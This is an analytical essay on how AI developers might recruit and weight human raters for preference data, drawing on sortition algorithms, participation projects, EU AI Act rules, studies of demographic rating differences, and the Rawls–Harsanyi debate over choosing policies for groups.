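Plotted against $W_A$ from 0 to 1, this variance curves upwards, so it is highest at one of the ends, where every user belongs to a single group. The worst case is therefore the larger of $\sigma^2/n_A$ and $\sigma^2/n_B$, which is smallest when $n_A = n_B$. The same reasoning works for $G$ groups. However the developer divides $n$ raters, some group gets at most $n/G$ of them, so the worst-case variance is at least $G\sigma^2/n$, and equal allocation achieves this minimum. In the worst case, an estimate from 1,000 raters in two groups is as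 precise as one from 500 raters if the groups are equal, but only as precise as one from 100 if the split is 900 and 100.

If the developer is confident that B's share will be between 10% and 30%, it does best to draw 20% of the pool from B rather than half. A pool of 1,000 people is then worth at least 941, whereas an even split could be worth as few as 610.

The rule also changes if one group is more divided than the other. In the earlier example, members of A preferred the blunt business advice with probability 0.9 and members of B with probability 0.2, which gives variances of 0.09 and 0.16. To make the two worst cases equal, the developer would hire 360 raters from A and 640 from B. It would have to estimate the variances from a pilot or while buying the labels.

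Equal allocation also depends on how the groups are defined. Danes, Norwegians and Swedes get one share of the raters if they are listed as one group, and three shares if they are listed separately. A developer that divides its pool equally therefore still has to decide who counts, because it must first choose the groups.

Capping large weights reduces noise, since these weights cause most of it, but can add more error than it removes. In the pool of 900 and 100, halving each B rater's weight to 2.5 raises the effective sample size from 360 to about 620. But B then counts for a third of the result instead of half. On the business advice, this makes the margin of error about one point narrower but puts the estimated preference for bluntness at 67%, 12 points above the correct figure of 55%.

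No weight can help a group that has no raters at all. If a group makes up one in a thousand of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people misses it entirely with probability

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If a group makes up one in a thousand of a model's users, a random sample needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including even one member, and one person's judgements are weak evidence of what the group thinks. For a model with a hundred million users, such a group would be 100,000 people. A developer that knows about the group can recruit its members directly, which is much cheaper than enlarging the whole sample until it includes enough of them.

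### Choosing a panel by lot

Sortition, the practice of choosing decision-makers by lot, also combines quotas with random selection. Organisers use it for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to discuss a policy and make recommendations. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that two such assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Sortition is most relevant to a developer when raters are supposed to hold authority, because a random draw gives people an equal claim to a place regardless of what they know.

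Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random and then choose a panel from those who volunteer. Some groups, such as college graduates, volunteer more often than others, so the organisers set quotas to make the panel resemble the population. These quotas make it harder to give every volunteer an equal chance of selection, because the few volunteers from an underrepresented group have to be chosen more often.

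In a simple example, eight people volunteer for a panel of two that must have one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Five of the volunteers are graduate women. The others are a non-graduate woman, a graduate man and a non-graduate man. Only two kinds of pairing meet the quotas: a graduate woman with the non-graduate man, or the non-graduate woman with the graduate man. If the organisers choose between them by tossing a coin, each graduate woman has a one in ten chance of a place and everyone else has a one in two chance. If they instead use a lottery that picks the first kind five times out of six, each graduate woman has a one in six chance, as do the non-graduate woman and the graduate man. No lottery can give every volunteer more than a one in six chance. The non-graduate man's chance is five in six, because the graduate women can serve only with him.

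Flanigan and colleagues devised an algorithm called LEXIMIN that solves this problem for real panels. It makes the smallest chance of selection as large as the quotas allow, then the second smallest, and so on. A real pool has far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery over them, and adds the panel that would improve that lottery most. It repeats these steps until no other panel would improve the lottery. The lottery is then the fairest possible, and the organisers draw a panel from it.

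The researchers compared LEXIMIN with an algorithm that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits such panels, had been using. In one case 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so an equal lottery without quotas would have given each a 6.4% chance. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. Across ten assemblies, the smallest chance any volunteer had under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of what an equal lottery would have given. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels.

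These are the chances of selection among volunteers, so somebody who never answers the invitation has none. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a blog post about the algorithm, says that quotas only "supposedly" compensate for an unrepresentative pool. The doubt is reasonable, because a person without a degree who volunteers for several weekends of political discussion may be quite unlike most people without degrees, and a quota on education can't reveal that difference.

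A company could also run a fair draw that outsiders have no way to verify. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan (2021) studies a draw in which the organisers prepare a fixed number of possible panels and then pick one by a uniform lottery. They can hold the lottery in public, for instance with numbered balls. Outsiders could then watch the selection, though not what the company later does with the panel's judgements.

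Half of the ten panels had fewer than 40 members, about the size of InstructGPT's team of contractors. A panel of that size could decide on a rule for a model but could hardly supply hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Sortition also doesn't tell a developer which population to draw from, because the organisers first need an area to send invitations to and a census to base quotas on.

### From sampled people and topics to a population

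A preference dataset samples topics as well as people. A rater who compares two answers about tax provides no information about how to talk about grief. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) covers both kinds of sampling together. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and usually assumes that everybody's preferences are known. In Qiu's version, the developer sees only a finite set of pairs, each containing one issue and one person's preference on it.

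The developer forms each pair by drawing an issue at random, with important issues more likely to come up, and then drawing a person from the population. It uses the pairs to choose a policy from a set $\mathcal{C}$. When each issue has two options, a policy's score is the proportion of people who agree with it, averaged over the issues. The developer can compute this score on its sample but wants it to be high for the population.

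A very flexible policy can fit the sample and still fail, much as a student can memorise the answers to past papers. Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, which here is the largest number of issues on which some policy in $\mathcal{C}$ could match every possible combination of answers. Qiu shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample score of every policy is within $\epsilon$ of its population score if the number of pairs is at least

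$$\frac{c\,d}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{d}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{C}$ and $c$ is some constant. Halving the permitted error therefore takes slightly more than four times as many pairs. A developer that picks the policy agreeing with most of its sample then ends up within $2\epsilon$ of the best policy available.

The formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for calculating how many raters to hire. A large language model is so flexible that the formula would give an enormous number, and its constant is unspecified. The pairs in a real dataset also aren't independent, because each rater usually judges many prompts. Doubling the number of raters shows much more about how a population divides than doubling the number of comparisons each rater makes.

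More importantly for a designer who doesn't know the users, Qiu's result applies only to the population that supplied the sample. It gives no guarantee if the eventual users are a different mix of groups, as they were in the business-advice example, or if they ask about different topics from those in the prompts the raters saw.

Nor does a good sample protect minorities. Qiu's score is an average, so a group with 30% of the population that disagrees with everyone else on every issue can lose every time, and a larger sample only makes that outcome more certain. When an issue has three or more options, Qiu proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a famous result about voting. If the issues are unconnected, no method based on samples can always do all of the following:

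- avoid ranking one option above another when everybody prefers the other;
- rank two options without regard to what people think of a third;
- settle on a definite ranking of two options, given enough data, whenever the population leans one way.

Even a designer who had solved every recruitment problem would have to give up one of these. Qiu leaves open whether people could gain by misreporting their preferences, which might matter if raters knew that a model would follow the preferences they reported.

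### Four attempts to recruit more widely

Several projects have tried to consult more people than the contractors a company would normally hire.

| Project | People | Where | How the organisers balanced the group | Reported effect on a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Census-matched samples in the UK and US, regional quotas elsewhere | None |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 | United States | Broad match to US adults | One principle added for Claude 3 |
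| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 | 19 countries | Spread across age, gender, race, education and AI use | Changes to its Model Spec announced |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | A subset of 2,215 balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None |

PRISM shows how much a sample can depend on the recruiting platform. Kirk and colleagues needed at least 300 people for a census-matched sample, and Prolific offered such samples only for the UK and US. Elsewhere they set up 33 separate national studies, with quotas meant to give each region of the world similar numbers. Even the matched samples were somewhat skewed relative to recent census figures, and the researchers could only partly correct this. They acknowledge that their participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated, that all of them speak English, and that people who do paid tasks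 online may have different motives from other people. The models they tested date from 2023, but the data are useful for studying who prefers what because each rating is linked to a detailed profile of the rater.

A later project, Community Alignment, collected 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Meta, describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They hired people through a labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour. They don't call even the balanced subset representative, because they matched it on age, gender and ethnicity but not on education or region. They use that word only for a separate survey, for which the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries to match the population on education and region as well.

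That survey exposed a problem that better recruitment can't solve. For each prompt, participants chose between a language model's default answer and three others that the researchers had generated and curated to express different values, such as traditional, secular and in between. Choices varied widely within every country. When the researchers put the same prompts to 21 language models, the English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. For most prompts, four answers from one model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security. A religious rater who has to choose between four secular answers can't record what she would have wanted.

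Zhang and colleagues found a simple improvement: asking one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. On average across models, this raised the proportion of sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The researchers then fine-tuned models on such data, and these models expressed the intended values much more reliably than models trained on ordinary samples. A language model did the choosing and scoring in these training tests, so they show that models can learn the intended values from such data, but they don't show that people were happier with the result.

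Collective Constitutional AI collected principles instead of ratings. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The two organisations turned the most widely supported proposals into a list of principles and trained a research model on it. Because only Americans were invited, the vote gives little guidance about what users elsewhere would want. In 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This small addition is the clearest case among the four projects of public input reaching a product.

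OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the public's views with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

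The 80% figure depends on prompts that OpenAI chose in advance. It also depends on a ranking model that OpenAI had already trained on human preference data, so the agreement may partly reflect earlier raters. OpenAI lists both points as limitations, along with the small number of participants and the requirement that they read English. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. OpenAI didn't ask participants afterwards whether the proposed changes captured what they had meant.

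OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest, and said the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training and evaluation, so changes to it can affect the models that people use. But the announcement doesn't report testing whether any model behaved differently as a result. Kirk et al. and Zhang et al. released their datasets for other researchers and don't report any changes to a deployed model.

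### Representative data under European law

A developer may also have a legal duty to choose representative data. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Providers must train and test these systems on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, though the Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the provider intends to use the system on. For a tool that screens job applications, these are the applicants, even though the users are recruiters, so the requirement extends beyond current users.

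These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, instead of 2 August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products covered by EU safety law.

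The amendments may also make it easier to check a pool for missing groups. A developer can't tell whether an ethnic or religious group is missing without recording raters' ethnicity or religion, which European data protection law restricts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. It is less clear whether that covers routine balancing of a pool of raters.

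Article 10 of the EU AI Act works because the provider of a high-risk system has to say what the system is for. A developer building a tool to screen applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal can name the target population, find out its makeup and compare the data with it. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no such specific purpose, and the Act has no equivalent rule about whom its raters should resemble. A company that later builds the nursing tool on that chatbot can test it on Portuguese applicants and add its own training data, but the chatbot's developer will already have chosen the raters whose judgements trained the underlying model.

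## Which differences between raters predict different judgements

A quota on age corrects a pool only if older and younger people judge responses differently. With two groups, the pool's average misses the users' average by

$$(b - W)(\mu_B - \mu_A)$$

where $b$ and $W$ are again group B's shares of the raters and of the users, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the proportions of each group who prefer a given response. In the business-advice example, B's share of the pool was 50 points too low and the groups' liking for bluntness differed by 70 points, so the pool was off by 35 points. If the groups were left-handers and right-handers, the second factor would probably be close to zero, and a shortage of left-handers wouldn't matter. A developer can sometimes look up the shares in a census, but it has to collect ratings to learn the gap.

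### Ratings from 1,095 Americans and Germans

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific. Each person rated five responses on toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. The prompts were all about gender, and some were hostile questions about women. The responses came from a model without safety training.

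The researchers then used a regression to separate the effects of country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. They report, for example, that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The regression results in the paper's extended version (2025) show that such figures are changes in odds, which sound larger than the differences in people's answers. The last column below converts them into differences in answers, assuming that half of the comparison group would agree with the description of a response.

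| Raters | Compared with | Description | Change in odds | Would agree, if 50% of the comparison group did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | +28% | 56% |
| Black | White | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
| Black | White | Sensitive | +58% | 61% |
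| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | −41% | 37% |

Of the 70 differences the researchers estimated, only these seven were statistically significant. All seven have p-values of about 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such result in 70 on average, so most of them are probably real. Country made no significant difference to any of the five judgements. Politics didn't significantly affect ratings of toxicity, and gender didn't significantly affect ratings of emotional awareness, so a quota that helps with one question may not help with another. The gender gap might be smaller on prompts that aren't about gender.

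### What training on different groups changed

Ali and colleagues next fine-tuned seven small models on the ratings of one group at a time, using DPO and equal numbers of ratings from the groups they were comparing. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings were rated emotionally aware 4.9 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings 4.6 points more often than those trained on Black raters' ratings.

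These last results probably arose because conservative and Black raters, who had seen more emotional awareness in the responses, marked fewer of them as failures and so gave the model less to correct. But GPT-4o-mini applied one idea of emotional awareness to every model. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but that doesn't show whether Black users would find the models trained on Black raters' judgements any less aware.

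The researchers also tested what to do when raters disagree. About three people had rated each response, and their ratings on the five-point scale differed in 85% of cases. Compared with the same models before fine-tuning, toxicity fell by:

- 0.242 when training kept every rating;
- 0.229 when it used the average rating;
- 0.158 when it used the majority's rating;
- 0.146 when it used one rater's answer;
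- 0.039 when it used only responses on which all raters agreed.

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and that dissent carries a useful signal. However, averaging, which also erases the record of who disagreed, did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting was a weak baseline because three people choosing among five options will often give three different answers. The researchers broke such ties at random, which amounts to picking one rater, and majority voting scored about the same as picking one rater. Requiring unanimity left only around 15% of the responses to learn from. The experiment is good evidence against discarding ratings, but weaker evidence that including minority views made the models less toxic. It also didn't test whether the people whom a majority would have outvoted preferred the resulting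 model.

Raters often disagree in ordinary preference datasets too. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure error explained less than a quarter of those disagreements.

### A study that found groups alike

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies about you, and asked ten people per dilemma which of two actions was preferable. One action expressed a trait (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness) and the other went against it. Across the 550 raters, support for each trait was consistent between the age, gender and nationality groups the researchers recorded. For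 instance, men and women both chose the assertive action 49% of the time.

The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups. This age gap of about five points is roughly the size of the gender gap in toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues describe as 18%. Expressed as odds, the age gap would be about 22%.

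Taubenfeld and colleagues also had little chance of finding some differences, because most of their raters came from the United States and the United Kingdom and their breakdown doesn't cover ethnicity or politics. Those two traits accounted for four of the seven differences in the earlier study. Groups with the same average could also disagree about individual dilemmas. Suppose younger raters favour confronting a colleague but not a parent, and older raters favour the reverse. Both groups would choose the assertive action half the time while disagreeing about every dilemma. A developer deciding whether to set a quota for age therefore needs to compare the groups dilemma by dilemma.

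### Variation within a group

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) allows comparisons between raters because many people rated the same conversations. 123 Americans each judged the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The researchers removed 19 careless raters, which left 104 ratings per conversation, while most projects collect three to five. They recruited raters by age and ethnicity, as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly.

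*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these conversations, in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of racist violence in the United States makes the gap easy to understand. However, the researchers chose this conversation from 350 as an illustration, and with groups this small, chance alone could produce a gap this wide in several of the 350.

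Even here, ethnicity is a poor guide to individuals. Someone who guessed that every Black rater said "unsafe" and that no White rater did would be right about 32 of the 48 people, or 67%. Guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right 52% of the time. Statisticians express the same idea by splitting the variance of the judgements $Y$ into a part within groups and a part between them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid G)]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid G])}_{\text{between groups}}$$

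For these 48 people, the difference between the two ethnic groups accounts for about 11% of the variance in whether they said "unsafe". If two groups are the same size and 45% of one and 50% of the other give a particular answer, a gap similar to the one between men and women over toxicity, group membership accounts for about 0.25% of the variance. With enough ratings, a researcher can be almost certain that such a gap exists, but knowing which group a person belongs to will barely help predict their answer.

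A group can matter even if it explains only a small share of the variance. A developer that recruited only White raters and followed the majority would not have flagged this conversation, although 61 of all 104 raters called it unsafe. Conversations like this one may also be rare in a dataset, and averaging over the whole dataset would then make the groups look more alike than they are on the questions where the difference matters.

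Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, so agreement was far from perfect in every group. Which group agrees most can also depend on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most when they counted how many people chose the most popular answer. One possible reason is that a group that calls nearly everything safe scores well on the second measure even if its members disagree about which few conversations are unsafe.

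The earlier projects fit this pattern. In PRISM, panels of white participants chose models that suited non-white participants less well, while Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within every country they surveyed.

### How much demographics explain

Homan and colleagues tried to measure this with 252 raters in the United States and India and 1,340 conversations, including the 350 described above. A statistical model that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variance in safety ratings. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised the figure to 60.4%.

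The 1.6% leaves out any steady effect of a rater's age or gender, because the first model already absorbed it by giving each rater a personal tendency to say "unsafe". Without the personal tendencies, the added characteristics explain 28.1%, but that figure is too high for demographics alone because it includes the phase of data collection. The last phase used different conversations, more of them unsafe, and phase was associated with the largest differences in the ratings. Demographics therefore probably explain much less than 28%, but the published figures don't show how much less. A cleaner test would measure how much the raters' personal tendencies vary, and then how much of that variation disappears when demographics are added to the model.

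The direction of some effects is uncertain too. Homan and colleagues call age a strong predictor, but they write in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe". A developer couldn't use that finding to predict whether a shortage of older raters would raise or lower the share of "safe" ratings in its data.

### Combinations of categories

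Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect on its own in this analysis, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were less than half those of White men. A developer that set one quota for women and another for Asians could fill both with either group. The choice might change its safety ratings without showing up in its records. If "Asian women" were analysed as a single category, the two effects might cancel out and go unnoticed.

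People who belong to two groups may differ from what either membership alone would suggest, which researchers call intersectionality. This is hard to study because each added trait multiplies the number of combinations, leaving fewer raters in each. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for ten raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, or 120 people. If they had also balanced two genders, each combination would have had five people. Adding three political leanings would have made 72 combinations, with fewer than two people in each.

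Homan and colleagues used a multilevel model, which makes estimates for small groups more stable by drawing on the rest of the data, but small groups remained hard to measure. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would say "unsafe" was 20% for conversations that experts had graded as benign and 53% for those graded as extremely harmful, while for White raters it rose by 11 points. The Indigenous estimates come from ten raters from several very different peoples. Among Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education, the odds of saying "unsafe" were about three times those of White raters, but the plausible range for that ratio was 0.79 to 15.7, which includes no difference. I would be reluctant to set a quota based on such estimates, but they are a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters and repeat the analysis.

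### Choosing raters by values or past ratings

If people disagree because of their values or experiences, a developer could recruit raters by those directly. In the study by Ali and colleagues, political leaning was the closest measure to a stated value. It predicted ratings of emotional awareness and sensitivity but not of toxicity, bias or helpfulness. Homan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 17,280 raters in which people who often saw others targeted by toxic posts were less likely to call a post toxic. No census records that experience, so an ordinary demographic quota could miss it.

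Asking about values takes only a few questions, but people don't always judge as their stated values suggest. Baum's passengers, for example, drive fast but believe that people should slow down. Past ratings avoid this problem because they record the behaviour the developer wants to predict. To collect them, the developer gives every candidate the same few comparisons and recruits according to the answers.

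In the business-advice example, members of group A prefer the blunt response with probability 0.9, and members of group B with probability 0.2. Suppose that only 10% of candidates belong to B, and that the developer has each candidate judge several similar comparisons independently, then assigns them to a group based on the majority of their answers.

| Screening comparisons | Members of A whom it places in A | Members of B whom it places in B | People placed in B who belong there |
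|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 47% |
| 3 | 97% | 90% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 92% |

If the developer screens candidates with one comparison, more than half the people recruited for B will actually be from A, because A is so much larger that its few unusual answers outnumber B's typical ones. Five comparisons mostly fix this, but finding 500 people for B would mean screening about 4,900 candidates, or about 24,500 comparisons. At a minute each and $28 an hour, the lowest rate that Zhang and colleagues paid, that would cost about $11,400, whereas asking for someone's age costs almost nothing. The developer can recover some of the money by reusing the screening answers as training data, if the prompts are useful.

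Screening also doesn't show how many future users resemble each group. A census gives the number of women over 60 in Kenya, but not the number of Kenyans who like blunt advice. The developer could estimate that number from a random sample of Kenyans, but screening was supposed to replace that kind of representative recruitment.

The harder problem is choosing the screening questions. Five comparisons about business advice sort people by how much bluntness they like, and two people who answer all five the same way may still disagree about grief or abortion. The developer could screen on a wider range of topics, but it would have to guess which ones future users will raise. Demographic categories are less precise on any single topic, but selecting raters by them doesn't make the pool depend on questions written before the product existed.

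When raters supply evidence about a known dispute, such as how blunt a business adviser should be, screening them by their values can find people on each side more reliably than an age quota. But if the raters form a panel with authority to decide, screening would let the developer choose members by how they are likely to vote. Choosing the panel by lottery with demographic quotas gives the developer less control over the outcome, and outsiders can check the panel against a census. The developer can then ask members about their values and publish the results, so that others can see whether the panel leans to one side.

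## Rules for choosing when it is unknown who will be served

A developer with good evidence about how several groups judge its models still has to release one model, and the groups may want different ones. Suppose it has trained three candidates, policies P, Q and R, and has asked members of groups A, B and C to rate their satisfaction with each one's answers from 0 to 100. The columns for A, B and C show each group's average scores, and the remaining columns show the results of four rules for choosing between the policies.

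| Policy | A | B | C | Average if users are 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | Average with equal weights | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 | 30 | 79 | 53.3 | 30 | 25 |
| Q | 70 | 65 | 45 | 67 | 60 | 45 | 20 |
| R | 60 | 60 | 55 | 59.5 | 58.3 | 55 | 30 |
| Choice | | | | P | Q | R | Q |

If the developer knows each group's share of future users, it can work out how satisfied the average user will be:

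$$\sum_g W_g\,u_g(\pi)$$

$W_g$ is group $g$'s share of the users, and $u_g(\pi)$ is its satisfaction with policy $\pi$. If 80% of users are in group A, policy P scores much higher than Q. A developer that doesn't know the shares could weight the groups equally, which favours Q.

Maximin picks the policy whose worst-off group does best. C is the worst-off group under all three policies, and R gives it the most. Minimax regret depends on what each group loses. A group's regret is the gap between the best score it could have had from any available policy and the score it gets:

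$$\max_{\pi'} u_g(\pi') - u_g(\pi)$$

A could have had 90, so it loses 20 points under Q. B loses nothing and C loses 10, so Q's largest regret is 20. The largest regret is 25 under P and 30 under R, so the developer releases Q. Researchers also build maximin and minimax regret into training, but here the developer uses them only to choose between finished models.

*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four criteria for choosing without probabilities, including equal weights, maximin and minimax regret. The fourth, Hurwicz's criterion, takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. If each counts for half, the criterion selects P because of A's 90, which is hard to defend as fairness between groups.

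A rough idea of the shares can be enough to make the choice, as in the business-advice example. If B and C will have equal numbers of users, P is best for the average user when A's share is above 50%, Q when it is between 20% and 50%, and R when it is below 20%.

A developer that is sure A will be a majority might still prefer R, because maximin can serve two purposes. R guarantees every group at least 55, so average satisfaction is also at least 55, whatever the mix of users. A developer could choose R out of caution about that mix, or because it thinks no group should do badly, even when it knows the mix exactly. The political philosopher John Rawls, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things". Minimax regret has the same two uses. For any mix of users, average satisfaction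 under Q is at most 20 points below what the best of the three policies would give.

### Choosing without knowing your place

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people agreeing on the basic institutions of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil hides their personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances, but they still know general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics. They can't rig the rules in their own favour because they don't know what would favour them. Someone choosing between P, Q and R from behind the veil would know the whole table, but not whether they will be in A, B or C.

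The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar idea in the 1950s, before Rawls first published on it, and he reached a different conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he asks someone to compare ways of organising a society of $n$ people as if they had an equal chance, $1/n$, of taking each person's place. He argues that a rational chooser maximises expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. That gives

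$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(\pi),$$

which is simply the average across everyone in the society.

In Harsanyi's argument, someone behind the veil has an equal chance of being each user, rather than of belonging to each group. If 80% of users belong to A, that person has an 80% chance of belonging to A, and the argument favours P. If the developer has no idea of the shares, the argument favours Q, because the average depends only on each group's expected share. A developer with no reason to think any group larger than another would expect each to make up a third.

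Harsanyi justifies the equal chance both as a reasonable assumption in complete ignorance and as an expression of the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. That principle is no reason to count two groups equally when one has eight times as many people as the other.

Rawls objects that people behind the veil have no evidence for any probabilities. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using them. If you can bet on a candidate either winning or losing an election, with a $100 prize either way, and you choose to bet on a win, you are treating it as at least as likely as a loss. By the same reasoning, someone who follows maximin acts as though the worst outcome were nearly certain, and Harsanyi sees no justification for such pessimism. Choosing R in the table requires less pessimism, though, because if A and B have equal shares, R gives the highest average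 once C makes up more than about 43% of users.

### Whether to protect the worst-off

Rawls thinks people behind the veil would guard against ending up at the bottom. He accepts that maximin is usually too cautious, but argues that it makes sense when people have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could end up with something intolerable under the other options. As Harsanyi reports, Rawls also thinks people can justify choosing maximin to others, including their own descendants, more easily than a choice based on equal chances. He also appeals to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. In his view, we violate this principle when we sacrifice one person's interests because somebody else would gain more.

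In Harsanyi's version, one person chooses by calculation, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rawls's version as a general agreement among the members of a society. An agreement needs the consent of whoever ends up in C, and they may find it hard to accept the delight of A's members as a reason for their own score of 30.

Harsanyi thinks maximin leads to absurd choices. Suppose you live in New York and can take either a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, which you can only reach by plane. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a crash, so under maximin you must take the dull job, however safe flying is.

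He makes a similar complaint about maximin as a standard of fairness. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. The drug would restore one to full health and give the other, who has terminal cancer, a few more months. Under maximin, the cancer patient gets the drug because they are worse off, although it would do the other patient much more good. The same can happen with the policies in the table. If a policy T gave A and B 100 points each and C 54, maximin would still favour R, which gives C one point more than T but A and B 40 points less each.

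Rawls answered that maximin is a principle for large-scale institutions, not for decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense", because a country that allocates medical care makes the same kind of choice as the doctor, but for hundreds of thousands of people. Rawls's answer also makes it unclear whether his argument covers chatbots. He meant his principles for the "basic structure" of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether that includes private companies. Some philosophers include only institutions that can coerce people by law, while others decide by how profoundly an institution affects people.

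The case for R depends partly on why C's members give P a low score. If they give P a score of 30 because it sounds a little stiff, they can tolerate it, and Harsanyi's average looks reasonable. If they do so because it misunderstands their questions about medicines, the outcome may be intolerable in Rawls's sense, and the case for R is much stronger. Even Harsanyi allows that maximin can be a useful approximation in practical fields such as taxation, partly because it requires less detailed comparisons of how much different people benefit.

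### What people choose for an AI assistant

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks what principles people would choose for AI if they didn't know who they were or what they believed. He expects the answer to vary with the kind of AI, since a personal assistant and a system that helps run a welfare service do different jobs. For many kinds of AI, he thinks people would want safety and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to want some human control and to oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

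Applied globally, a strong version of this last principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. That demands much more than choosing R, because the world's poorest people may not belong to A, B or C.

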